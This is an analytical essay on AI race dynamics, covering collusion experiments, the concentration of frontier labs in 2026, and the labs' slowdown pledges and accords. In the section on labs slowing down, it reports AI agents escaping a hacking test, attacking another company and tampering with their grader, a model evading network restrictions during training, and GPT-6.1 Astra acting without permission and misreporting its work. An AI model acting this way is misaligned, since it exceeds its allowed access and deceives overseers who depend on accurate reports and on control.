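The structure of the game may explain much of this. Deployment usually ends the game, so a team that breaks an agreement on the last turn faces no retaliation, as in any repeated game with a known last round. Players also have nothing real to lose in a simulated catastrophe, and they may prefer a dramatic ending to a delay.

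The designers also built some of the pattern into the rules. They set up the game so that companies race ahead and create problems unless governments act early. After a treaty, the facilitator may secretly ask each team whether to comply or defect, which could prompt players to consider cheating. The facilitators report that nationalising companies is easier in China, but the rules require a team playing the US government to pass extra checks first.

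The evidence comes mainly from the memories of three facilitators, who also helped design the game and write the paper. They had filled in a record form for only 17 of the 43 games. Groups usually heard about the game by word of mouth, and five of the sessions took place at conferences of the effective altruism movement, where concern about AI risk is widespread. At least 39 games included someone who worked in AI development or governance or was training to do so. Their background makes the play more realistic, but they may also have arrived expecting a race.

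The games offer a hint about how the number of competitors affects a race. By the later turns, four teams had often become two blocs, and the race did not get calmer. Gruetzemacher and colleagues think nationalisation, particularly combined with an international agreement, offered the best chance of a good ending, because fewer parties then had to coordinate. But AI was also becoming more powerful as the blocs formed, and the facilitators didn't run otherwise identical games with different numbers of teams, so the games can't isolate the effect of having fewer competitors. They suggest ways a race could go wrong but don't measure how likely those are.

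### Adding firms to a market

Experimental economists have varied the number of players much more systematically. In the most common design, each participant runs a firm and chooses how much to produce. Producing more increases a firm's sales but lowers the price for everyone. Keeping output low is therefore a form of restraint, and firms collude when they all do it.

In *Two are Few and Four are Many*, Huck, Normann and Oechssler (2001) ran such markets with two, three, four and five firms. Firms in two-firm markets sometimes colluded. Three firms tended to produce about as much as in the equilibrium of a one-shot game, where no firm limits its output to benefit the others. Groups of four or five firms never colluded and often produced more than the equilibrium amount.

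Horstmann, Krämer and Schnurr (2018), in *Number Effects and Tacit Collusion in Experimental Oligopolies*, combined the results of earlier studies and ran two experiments with 368 participants. Collusion declined from two firms to three, and again from three to four. Earlier research had not established the second decline, which Horstmann and colleagues found whether or not the firms were equal.

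This is limited evidence that restraint is easier with fewer labs, because adding a firm to such a market not only raises the number of players but also makes colluding less attractive compared with cheating. With the usual payoffs, the weight that firms must place on the future to sustain collusion rises from 0.53 with two firms to 0.61 with four.

Hanaki and Masiliūnas (2021) separated the two effects in *Market Concentration and Incentives to Collude in Cournot Oligopoly Experiments*. They changed the game so that a firm's profit depended on its rivals' average output instead of their total output. Whether there were two, three or four firms, each then earned 530 if all colluded and 386 in the equilibrium of the one-shot game, and the temptation to cheat was the same. Participants faced the same rivals for 20 rounds.

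With the usual payoffs, smaller markets were more collusive, as in earlier experiments. With the adjusted payoffs, the number of firms had no effect on average output or profit, but firms in smaller markets made both collusive and fiercely competitive choices more often. The researchers conclude that competition authorities should pay attention to firms' incentives, not just the number of firms. For AI labs, this would mean that a merger encourages restraint only if it changes what the labs gain from restraint or from speeding up.

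### When more players mean more doubt

Martínez-Martínez and Normann (2025), in *Cooperation in Multiplayer Dilemmas*, also held incentives constant but found a large effect of group size. Their 142 participants played repeated prisoner's dilemmas in groups of two, three, four, six and nine. At every group size, each player earned points at a rate of 14 if all cooperated and 10 if all defected. In the basic version, a lone defector earned 18 and a lone cooperator earned 6. Players could change their choice at any moment, and games ended at random, after about a minute on average.

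Cooperation fell from 57 percent in pairs to 13 percent in groups of nine. Groups of two or three often cooperated fully, but groups of four or more rarely or never did. Over the 21 games each person played, pairs and groups of three learned to cooperate more, while larger groups did not.

The usual threshold for sustaining cooperation can't explain this, because it was the same for every group size. Martínez-Martínez and Normann attribute the effect to players' uncertainty about what the others will do. If each rival is 80 percent likely to cooperate, a player with one rival has an 80 percent chance of full cooperation. The chance falls to 51 percent with three rivals and 17 percent with eight. Cooperating therefore becomes riskier as the group grows, since a single defector is enough to set off retaliation.

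Suppose each rival is equally likely to defect forever or to cooperate until someone defects. In the basic version, cooperation is then worthwhile only if players give the next round a weight of at least 0.67 in a pair, 0.80 in a group of three and 0.89 in a group of four. If players were sure that their rivals would cooperate until someone defected, the threshold would be 0.50 in all three cases. The weight in the experiment was higher than all of these figures, so doubt about rivals would lead us to expect less cooperation in larger groups, but it does not fully explain why they cooperated so little.

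The same reasoning weakens one of the more hopeful results about large races. In the earlier example where each lab that speeds up gains 3 and does a harm of 1 to every lab, the threat of everyone racing becomes a stronger deterrent as labs join. But this assumes that each lab is sure the others will hold back as long as it does. With doubt, the weight that labs must place on the next round changes as follows:

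| Number of labs | 4 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Each rival is certain to hold back** | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.22 |
| **Each rival is 90% likely to hold back** | 0.73 | 0.60 | 0.42 |
| **Each rival is 50% likely to hold back** | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.99 |

Having more labs in this race still makes restraint easier to sustain if the labs trust one another, but not if they think each rival is as likely as not to speed up.

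The two experiments that held incentives constant therefore produced conflicting results, possibly because their designs differed. Hanaki and Masiliūnas used a fixed number of rounds, for which theory predicts no lasting collusion in a market of any size, and tested no more than four firms. Martínez-Martínez and Normann tested groups of up to nine in games with no known end, where players had more to gain from trusting one another. Frontier labs don't know when their race will end, so the second design seems closer to their situation. However, its participants could see only how many others were cooperating. In groups of more than two, they couldn't tell who had defected, whereas an inspector could identify a lab that broke an agreement.

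Cooperation fell sharply in some sessions of the same experiment, where players could choose any level of cooperation with a slider. This result is less encouraging for labs, which can also speed up by a little or a lot. A limit that a lab either keeps or breaks might be easier to sustain than a general promise to go slower.

Communication may also reduce doubt. *Explicit vs. Tacit Collusion* (Fonseca and Normann, 2012) found that firms in its price-setting markets earned more when they could talk, however many firms there were. The benefit of talking did not rise or fall steadily with the number of firms. Talking may likewise help labs overcome some of the disadvantage of a larger field, if competition law allows them to discuss limits on speed.

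### When larger groups cooperate as well or better

Cooperation can hold up as groups grow. In public goods experiments, people decide how much to contribute to a fund that benefits everyone in their group. Hanaki and Masiliūnas describe a 1988 experiment in which Mark Isaac and James Walker compared groups of four and ten. Contributions were lower in the larger group only when each member got back less of every contribution than members of the smaller group did.

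The condition where contributions fell resembles the model of an AI race in which a fixed total harm is split among the labs. The other condition resembles the model in which each lab suffers the same harm however many labs there are. The way harm spreads therefore seems to matter in experiments as well as in theory.

Martínez-Martínez and Normann's review also includes experiments in which larger groups cooperated more. In one experiment with 1,110 people, contributions rose with group size across groups of 10, 40 and 100. In another, groups of eight contributed more than groups of four when each member's return from contributions was low, but less when it was high. Most of these groups had many more members than there are frontier AI developers, and a small payment from a common fund is a poor model of the benefit of avoiding a catastrophe.

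In experiments, groups of two or three players often cooperate more than larger groups, which fits models in which extra labs weaken each lab's incentive to hold back. The market experiments don't test the prediction that a shared catastrophe could make the threat of a larger race more effective, because their worst outcome is low profit and one firm's mistake can't end the game for all the others. They also don't test the effect of a dominant prize, which accounts for much of the pressure to race in Gan's model.

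The three studies of AI races can't fill these gaps, because none of them compared races with few and many players in which one player's risk-taking endangered the others. Nobody had to pay to enter these races, so the studies also can't show whether players who had invested heavily to get in, and knew that few others could follow, would be careful to protect their investment or race harder to recover it.

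## How concentrated frontier AI development is

AI labs have to pay to enter the race, and in late 2026 only two or three companies were at the frontier. That doesn't show that the field shrank to this size, or that the other labs are too far behind to affect the race.

### Who leads

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra were nearly level at the top of Epoch AI's index of AI capability in November 2026, according to the research group's *Our latest work*. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that Fable 5.2 leads another index, from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, only at its maximum effort setting, and that it ties with its closest rivals one setting lower.

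Most observers put Google in the same group. *Who Will Make Money on AI?*, published in May 2026 by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, lists OpenAI, Anthropic and Google as the leaders. It describes Meta, xAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek as still in contention.

The gaps between leading developers' models look small when ordinary users judge them. In the Arena rankings, people choose between two models' answers without knowing which model wrote which. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* lists March 2026 ratings of 1,503 for Anthropic, 1,495 for xAI, 1,494 for Google, 1,481 for OpenAI, 1,449 for Alibaba and 1,424 for DeepSeek. Anthropic's 22-point lead over OpenAI means that people prefer its model to OpenAI's about 53 percent of the time, and they prefer it to DeepSeek's about 61 percent of the time.

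The gaps between labs are larger on harder tests. According to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, Fable 5.2 scores 65 on the Artificial Analysis index, and the best Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scores 47. Models from OpenAI, Google and Meta score in between.

The count also depends on whether the threshold is fixed or rises as the best models improve. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it had almost no competition at that level. By October 2024, 14 companies had surpassed the original GPT-4, according to the INET summary of Korinek and Vipra's work. The number of companies at the frontier, however, stayed small.

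### How far behind the followers are

Most followers publish open-weight models, so researchers usually measure the lag between these and the proprietary leaders. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) takes an open model's score and looks up when a publicly available proprietary model first reached it. On 3 December 2026, the best open model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, and Claude Fable 5.1 had reached its score 93 days earlier. The best American open model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind.

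Other tests mostly give longer lags. The figures below also draw on Epoch AI's capability index, the cybersecurity results in its *Open-weight models*, and *How far behind are open models?*, an online analysis of 17 benchmarks.

| Test | Lag of the best open models |
|---|---|
| **Artificial Analysis Progress Index, December 2026** | 3 months |
| **Epoch AI's capability index, average from January to May 2026** | 4 months |
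| **Epoch AI's cybersecurity index, October 2026** | 6 to 7 months |
| **Benchmarks with public questions** | 4 to 6 months |
| **Benchmarks with private questions** | 8 to 10 months |

Developers can tune a model to public questions, or train on them by accident, so the private benchmarks may measure general ability better. These lags exclude models that the leaders have built but not released, so the real lead could be longer.

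Open models were much further behind in 2023. SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up* scores models relative to the best of their era on each test. Meta's Llama 2, from 2023, averaged 39.9 against 75.7 for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, which wasn't the best model available. In December 2024, DeepSeek V3 averaged 94.1 against 95.5 for GPT-4o.

Analysts disagree about the trend since then. *How far behind are open models?* finds that the gap was smallest around January 2025 and has grown since. But *How far behind is open-source AI?*, by yaroslavvb, finds that the gap was widest in December 2024, at almost 10 months, and later shrank to between 2 and 3.5 months. The two analyses use different tests and reach opposite results, so it would be rash to claim that the followers are either catching up or dropping out.

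Whether a lab a few months behind counts as a competitor depends on how much a lead improves a lab's chances of winning. With the illustrative sensitivity in Gan's model, a three-month lead multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by only 1.25, and a nine-month lead roughly doubles them. On those figures, labs a few months behind still compete, and a count of two or three labs understates the competition. If self-improving AI made a small lead decisive, the labs behind would hardly matter.

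The lag measures the leaders' past progress, so it doesn't show how long the followers would need to catch up if the leaders stopped. Followers learn partly from the leaders' models and might slow down without new ones.

### What the concentration index measures

Competition authorities often measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, the sum of the squares of the firms' percentage market shares. Four equal firms score 4 × 25² = 2,500, and a monopoly scores 100² = 10,000. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal firms that would produce the same score. US agencies treat a market as highly concentrated above 1,800, which is equivalent to between five and six equal firms.

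Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, calculates the index for each layer of the AI supply chain and finds that the model layer is among the least concentrated. The same formula gives a different result when applied to the labs' compute or revenue.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute five labs were using at the end of 2025, measured in Nvidia H100 chip equivalents. OpenAI had about 1.74 million, Google DeepMind 1.58 million, Anthropic 1.19 million, Meta 1.00 million and xAI, now part of SpaceX, 0.62 million. The ranking is uncertain, since Google DeepMind's figure could be from 1 million to 2.5 million.

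The Decoder's *AI startup revenue hits 80 billion* reports that Anthropic and OpenAI take 89 percent of the revenue of 34 AI start-ups. Even if the two split that share equally, the Herfindahl-Hirschman index would be about 3,960.

| What the firms share | Index | Equivalent number of equal firms |
|---|---|---|
| **Use of AI models** | 1,150 | 8.7 |
| **Cloud computing** | 1,410 | 7.1 |
| **Compute of the five labs** | 2,220 | 4.5 |
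| **Revenue of the 34 start-ups** | At least 3,960 | At most 2.5 |
| **High-bandwidth memory for AI chips** | 4,174 | 2.4 |
| **Advanced chip packaging** | 8,100 | 1.2 |
| **Machines for printing the most advanced chips** | 10,000 | 1 |

Usage is less concentrated than revenue, partly because cheap models can attract many users without earning much. CNAS cites an analysis in which open-weight models have about 30 percent of the market and cost about 90 percent less to use than comparable closed models.

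Akimitsu warns that the index is misleading when it covers too broad a market. The market for AI use seems too broad for measuring concentration in the race. Someone who wants help with a letter can switch from a frontier model to a cheap one, but the cheap model's developer may have no chance of building the most capable AI first.

The revenue figure has the opposite fault, because it leaves out Google and Meta, which aren't start-ups. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) puts Anthropic's revenue at $65 billion a year and OpenAI's at more than $40 billion in the summer of 2026, together a little over half of the generative AI market. The comparison favors Anthropic, because Anthropic counts the full price of its sales through cloud platforms, while OpenAI counts only its own share.

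The compute figure is the closest measure of the labs' ability to compete at the frontier, though it leaves out all developers but the five and includes the chips they use to serve customers.

### Cheaper to follow, dearer to lead

Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of using a model to reach a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. *The Price of Progress* (2025) likewise finds that the price of a given level of performance has fallen fast, but that the total cost of running the benchmarks has stayed flat or risen.

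The cost of competing at the frontier has risen steeply. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget.

Labs rarely disclose what a single training run costs. In late 2024, Korinek and Vipra put the cost of the largest runs at hundreds of millions of dollars and cited projections of a billion or more within a few years. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on training in all of 2025. A single run probably costs much less than that, since most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than final runs. A newcomer would need to experiment too, so the annual total is a better guide to the entry cost than the cost of one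 run.

Suppose a leading lab spends $10 billion to reach a new level of capability and, a year later, $40 billion to reach the next. If the cost of building a model fell as fast as the cost of using one, a follower could reach the first level a year after the leader for less than $1 billion. Epoch's figure covers only the cost of use, so the real saving may be smaller. But the example shows how a few leaders can coexist with many followers, and why the followers' success doesn't make it cheap to take the lead.

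Cheap imitation also gives the leading labs a commercial reason to keep improving their models, even if no rival is about to overtake them. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that the best open models able to run on a consumer graphics chip are a year or less behind the frontier. A lab that stopped improving its models would soon be selling something that customers could run at home.

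They have also committed to spending far into the future. Anthropic's revenue reached $17 billion in the third quarter, but Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that the company still made an operating loss. Its spending commitments came to $895.4 billion, nearly all for compute and infrastructure, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1*. That equals about 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate, so the company needs its sales to keep growing.

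However, a lab that falls behind can recover some of this spending by supplying computing power to a leader, which makes the leader stronger. In 2026, xAI agreed to rent Anthropic its entire Colossus 1 data centre and part of Colossus 2 for up to $15 billion a year, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026).

### What keeps newcomers out

A typical one-gigawatt AI data centre costs $38 billion to build, but a lab doesn't need to earn that money first. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* traces nearly $50 billion of debt financing Anthropic's data centres. Lenders provided much of it before the company's revenue surged in 2026. A newcomer that investors believed in might raise similar sums.

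A newcomer would then have to find chips. *AI's compute wars* (Axios, 2026) reports that the largest cloud companies expected to spend nearly $700 billion on capital projects in 2026 and still couldn't meet demand. Computing gets cheaper over the years as chips improve, but Epoch AI found that the price of renting AI chips rose by about 30 percent in 2026. One firm does close to 90 percent of the advanced packaging that AI chips need, and three firms make nearly all the high-bandwidth memory. Labs that reserved capacity years ahead have a claim on this supply that a newcomer lacks.

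Nvidia, the dominant chip designer, may have an interest in keeping many labs in the race, because a supplier with several competing customers is in a stronger position than one with a single large customer. It has invested in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, as well as smaller developers such as Mistral and Thinking Machines Lab.

At the end of 2025, the top five frontier labs probably used less than half of the world's AI compute. OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15 to 20 percent, but their share is growing. In an illustration by Epoch AI, the two companies start with 20 percent, quadruple their compute every year while the world total triples, and have about 80 percent within five years.

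Talent and data are harder to weigh. CNAS reports that labs have offered some engineers pay packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars, which suggests that few people have the necessary skills. But people can leave to found rivals and take their knowledge with them. Korinek and Vipra thought the scarcity of public text would favour companies with data of their own. Since then, labs have shifted much of their compute to post-training, in which a model practises tasks and learns from feedback. A newcomer therefore now needs well-designed tasks at least as much as a huge archive of data. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, cites an estimate that post-training used about 5 percent of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined compute in early 2024 and is projected to use 55 percent in late 2026.

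AI that speeds up AI research may become the strongest force for concentration. Spending on coding agents by OpenAI's researchers has been doubling roughly every month, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*, and Claude wrote more than 90 percent of the contributions to Anthropic's code in September 2026. These figures show how much the labs use their own models, but not whether the leaders are pulling away. The lag of three or four months between public models gives little sign of that so far, though a gap between unreleased models could grow without showing up in it.

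### How followers keep up

Followers can build on open-weight models or use distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all say they have caught Chinese companies distilling their models in violation of their terms of service. Several of China's leading labs deny that their progress depends on distillation. CNAS considers it unclear how much the followers' progress depends on it. The degree of dependence matters for entry because labs seldom take the lead by copying.

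CNAS describes a scenario in which followers copy so quickly that the leaders can no longer justify paying for the next generation of models. Progress at the frontier would then stall without any agreement to slow down. This hasn't happened yet. Followers have been within a few months of the leaders since at least 2025, but the two largest labs have still tripled or quadrupled their compute spending each year.

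Smaller companies known as neolabs are looking for training methods that need less compute, which could lower the entry cost. Many governments want "sovereign AI", meaning systems under their own control, but CNAS finds that most such projects still rely on foreign chips and models. These projects add customers and perhaps followers, rather than new competitors at the frontier.

### Chinese labs and the chip rule

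China shows how much chips matter, because its labs have talent, state backing and a large home market but are short of advanced chips and memory. Qian argues that the country's abundant electricity can't make up for this shortage. According to Epoch AI, a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia that uses the company's own chips has about 7 percent of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2, the world's largest AI data centre. The shortage also makes recruitment harder, because researchers want chips to experiment with. Qian adds that Chinese labs pay about an eighth of what American labs do, and that of 100 leading Chinese-born researchers at US institutions in 2019, 87 were still at US institutions in 2025.

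China's six leading AI firms also earn little from AI, about a tenth as much as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. Yet one of their models was only three months behind on Raschka's measure, which is good evidence that following the leaders is cheap.

Chinese labs had got around American export controls partly by renting chips in other Asian countries. Since 19 November 2026, a US rule has required licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. Tom's Hardware cites reports that the developer Zhipu has delayed releases because it has less access to chips, and that data centres in the region now have spare capacity. The publication estimates that Chinese labs, now three to six months behind, could fall nine months behind if measures against distillation also work.

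That estimate is a forecast. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro two weeks before the rule took effect, so the lag in early December doesn't show how the rule affects training. The controls could also backfire by giving Chinese labs more reason to switch to domestic chips, as DeepSeek is trying to do with Huawei's. For now, the controls act as a barrier to entry that a lab can't overcome with money. They are more likely to keep Chinese labs from taking the lead than to stop them from following.

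### Whether the market has tipped

A market tips when an early lead makes it easier to gain more customers, until one or a few firms have nearly all of the market. Korinek and Vipra saw this risk in AI in 2024, even though competition was fierce at the time. A larger lab can spread the cost of training over more customers and sell the same model to many industries. Its users generate data that improve the next model, and they may stay because switching is inconvenient.

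Revenue has since become concentrated much as this argument predicts. You and Bye report that every dedicated model developer other than OpenAI and Anthropic was earning less than $1 billion a year in late 2025 or 2026. But OpenAI, the early leader, was overtaken by Anthropic, whose annual revenue rate rose from $1 billion at the start of 2025 to $65 billion in July 2026, largely because of its coding tools. OpenAI had about a billion users, but their data and habits didn't keep it ahead. A leading lab can still lose its lead to a better product, so it has to keep competing.

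CNAS thinks the market will most likely remain between monopoly and open competition, with high barriers to entry but no securely dominant firm. Monopoly would become more likely if the intelligence feedback loop that Korinek and Vipra describe put one lab far ahead of the others. CNAS expects governments to find a handful of firms easier to influence than an open market, where companies may resent paying for precautions that their rivals skip. It adds that the benefit depends on whether those few firms can avoid racing each other, which is the question the models in the earlier sections are meant to answer.

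OpenAI was nearly alone at the frontier in early 2023. Korinek and Vipra counted four top-ranked labs in November 2024, the Arena ratings put four companies within 25 points in March 2026, and two or three led at the end of 2026. These counts use different tests, so a change of one or two means little, but none of them shows a large group of leaders that later shrank, so "collapse into oligopoly" describes this history poorly. Over the same period, the cost of staying at the frontier multiplied and the number of capable followers grew.

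Rising costs could still shrink the leading group. Epoch AI expects AI capital spending to approach $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1 percent of world output, and doubts that it can keep growing at the recent pace unless AI transforms the economy. A shortage of capital or chips might force out the third or fourth lab, or slow the leaders enough for others to catch up. Gan's comparison of two, three and four labs is therefore more relevant to this industry than a comparison of three labs with thirty.

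## What the leading labs have done about slowing down

During 2026 the heads of the leading labs said publicly that AI might be advancing too fast, and at least two labs slowed some of their own work. Labs might ask for rules because they are in a prisoner's dilemma or a coordination game, or because they are a cartel that wants to keep newcomers out. Their voluntary sacrifices are therefore better evidence of which situation they are in than their requests for rules.

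### A promise that depends on rivals

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitments to pause development unilaterally. According to The Next Web, the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, cited that decision in November when it organised a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". By June, Anthropic had made a weaker pledge, to slow down if every rival did too. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post, calls this "a pledge that never has to be kept", since at least one rival will always refuse.

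A lab that slows down alone gets the sucker's payoff in a prisoner's dilemma and also does badly in a coordination game, so in either game it would be expected to abandon an unconditional promise. If every rival did slow down, Anthropic would want to keep its conditional pledge in a coordination game but would be tempted to break it in a prisoner's dilemma. That condition has never been met, so nobody has seen which it would do. Anthropic also filed confidentially to go public in 2026, and a duty to stop work could have worried investors even if the company had no rivals.

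### Labs that slowed down alone

In July 2026 about 1,200 AI agents escaped from a test of their hacking skills at OpenAI. Hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and tried to tamper with the system that was grading them, according to *AI Pacing Agreements*, a guide to the legal issues by the law firm Holland & Knight. On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had paused some frontier training and moved resources to safety (Heath 2026, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*). PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* contrasts this with Meta, which was speeding up.

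Anthropic has also delayed some of its work. Tech Trenches describes two cases, which appear here with OpenAI's:

| Lab | What it delayed | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| **Anthropic** | Release of its Mythos model | February to June 2026 |
| **OpenAI** | Reinforcement learning on models meant for release | Two weeks in summer 2026 |
| **OpenAI** | Its largest planned training run | Still on hold in mid-September 2026 |
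| **OpenAI** | Its next Astra model | October to November 2026 |
| **Anthropic** | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks, from November 2026 to January 2027 |

These delays fit richer models but not the simplest prisoner's dilemma, in which no lab slows down without a rule. In Gan's model, even a racing lab slows down when it learns that waiting would remove more danger than it had thought. OpenAI could have learned this from the July incident without changing its view of its rivals. A lab also has private reasons to be careful, since it may face lawsuits and lose customers if its agents break into other companies' systems.

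The delays were also short. In Gan's model, with a sensitivity value chosen for illustration, a six-week delay reduces a lab's odds of beating an equal rival by about a tenth. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in October that holding back Mythos had probably lost the company "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". That is a larger loss, but Amodei is the only source for its size.

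Commercial interest is an even simpler explanation for OpenAI's decision on 28 September to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the model was better than its predecessor at completing complex tasks but worse at staying within users' limits. It sometimes carried on without asking permission, or misreported what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar" (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). A business that hands work to an AI agent would regard these faults as defects, so OpenAI might have held the model back even if it cared only about sales.

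Concern about safety probably played a part too. A week earlier, another OpenAI model had got around network restrictions during training and reached a public chatbot. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the company's monitoring raised an alert after 15 minutes, but the training run continued for about another two and a half hours. OpenAI then stopped training its most powerful models until it had added precautions. In November it released GPT-6.2 Astra, which was soon nearly level with Anthropic's best model. OpenAI therefore stayed at the frontier despite shelving GPT-6.1 Astra, though it may have lost some sales.

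### The call for everyone to slow down

By 30 July more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter urging the US government to support an international framework that could slow AI development. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described a growing belief that a slowdown might be necessary but that no lab could risk going first. The Business Times' *‘Gambling with our lives’* (2026) reports, citing people familiar with the meeting, that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff in early September that the company might slow down together with other labs, but that some of them might not agree.

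On 12 September Amodei published an essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Amodei had seen little sense in slowing down in 2023, when models were too weak to act as agents or carry out serious cyberattacks. An extra year or two before models reached critical capabilities could now greatly reduce the risk, the essay argued, if labs spent it on safety. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* sets out the plan:

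1. Each lab gives outside evaluators lasting access to its systems, similar to an employee's. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for others.
2. Labs in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, including China.

Altman endorsed the idea the same day and promised that OpenAI would admit evaluators too. Elon Musk, who had earlier suggested that labs review one another's models before release, wrote "Dario is right". *From AI race to AI brakes* (Sharma, 2026) reports that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind linked the essay to his own proposal for an industry body that would test frontier models.

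The replies look like moves in a coordination game in which each lab had been waiting for another to go first. OpenAI matched Anthropic's promise within hours, without a regulator forcing either company to act. But the promise was about inspection. No lab responded to the essay by limiting its speed, and Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days later.

In his second essay, published on 30 November, Amodei committed Anthropic to waiting 14 days before using each new frontier model to help build the next. He also asked Congress to require every frontier lab to wait 60 to 90 days. A lab in a prisoner's dilemma would accept a short delay alone and a much longer one if the law imposed it on every lab. The same behavior could come from a lab in a coordination game that doubted its rivals would wait, or from one that expected a long wait to hurt its rivals more than itself.

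The agreement among a few chief executives can't show that having few labs made agreement easier, because other things could explain it. The leading labs all learned of the July incident, so their chief executives could have changed their minds at the same time without influencing one another. Employees were resigning in protest, one of them with a post that drew more than 150 million views, and both OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares, so each had reason to look responsible. There is also no AI industry with ten leading labs to compare with this one.

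### An accord without a speed limit

On 29 September six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page voluntary agreement. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* names them as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, attended but did not sign.

Each signatory agreed to monitor its models for dangerous capabilities and misbehaviour, and to have an internal team check that the monitoring works. Each also agreed to bring in an outside auditor and put an independent board committee in charge of oversight. The companies will meet regularly to develop standards, which could later become law. President Trump called the accord "morally binding", but no one can enforce it in court. As Gan notes, it has no penalties and does not limit how fast labs develop AI. *Trump's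 AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the accord as telling the companies to press ahead and police themselves.

A lab could sign the accord without giving up any of the advantage of speed, whether it was in a prisoner's dilemma or in a Deadlock, where it would not want to slow down anyway. Signing probably changed little for the companies, since the major labs were already testing their models before release. The accord may also omit speed because of who hosted it. Two weeks earlier, Trump had rejected a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins".

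Still, regular meetings and outside auditors could be useful if the companies later wanted to limit their speed. The more durable cartels that Levenstein and Suslow studied relied on industry associations and regular reporting. The accord creates some of these arrangements, but so far the companies haven't agreed on a speed to monitor.

### Whether anyone could see a slowdown

Nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date for training its next model, so outsiders can't check whether the company postponed training. Tech Trenches makes this objection but accepts that there was probably some delay. Its reason is that Anthropic had disclosed a delay of more than a month in its October share prospectus, where a false statement would carry legal risk. The 14-day wait is even harder to check, because safety work is exempt and Anthropic decides which research counts as safety work.

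The best outside evidence comes from the evaluator METR. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November, METR used internal data to estimate that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Most of the increase probably came from AI helping with the research.

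Anthropic was speeding up while its chief executive was asking the industry to slow down. A prisoner's dilemma predicts this, but the assessment came less than two months after the first essay, so some of the improvement must have come from earlier decisions. A lab also speeds up without choosing to if its AI tools improve while it keeps the same staff and the same share of compute on capability research. It would have to cut back on that research to keep its old pace. We can't tell from METR's estimate how fast Anthropic would have gone if Amodei had never called for restraint.

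Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying the evidence could help other developers accelerate. This may be a sensible precaution, but rivals might need that evidence before they would trust Anthropic to keep to a limit. An evaluator can partly solve this problem by seeing the evidence and publishing only a conclusion, as METR did. METR separately criticised Anthropic's August risk report for understating the acceleration. On 10 November, Anthropic said it had met its safety policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress, though it based this on what it expected rather than what it had observed.

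Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, finds that the labs have let evaluators in but haven't given them as much access as an employee, partly to protect trade secrets. These gaps in access matter because hidden capabilities threaten restraint in Fudenberg and Koh's pacing model. The limit that evaluators were checking would also be hard to define. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, argues in ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk* that nobody can measure the frontier. A rule about waiting times or compute would avoid measuring capability directly, but labs could follow it and still speed up by finding better algorithms.

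### Why rivals can't simply agree

American competition law gives labs a reason not to promise one another that they will slow down. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat some agreements, such as those to fix prices or simply to limit output, as illegal "per se", without considering whether the agreement did any good. They judge others under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm.

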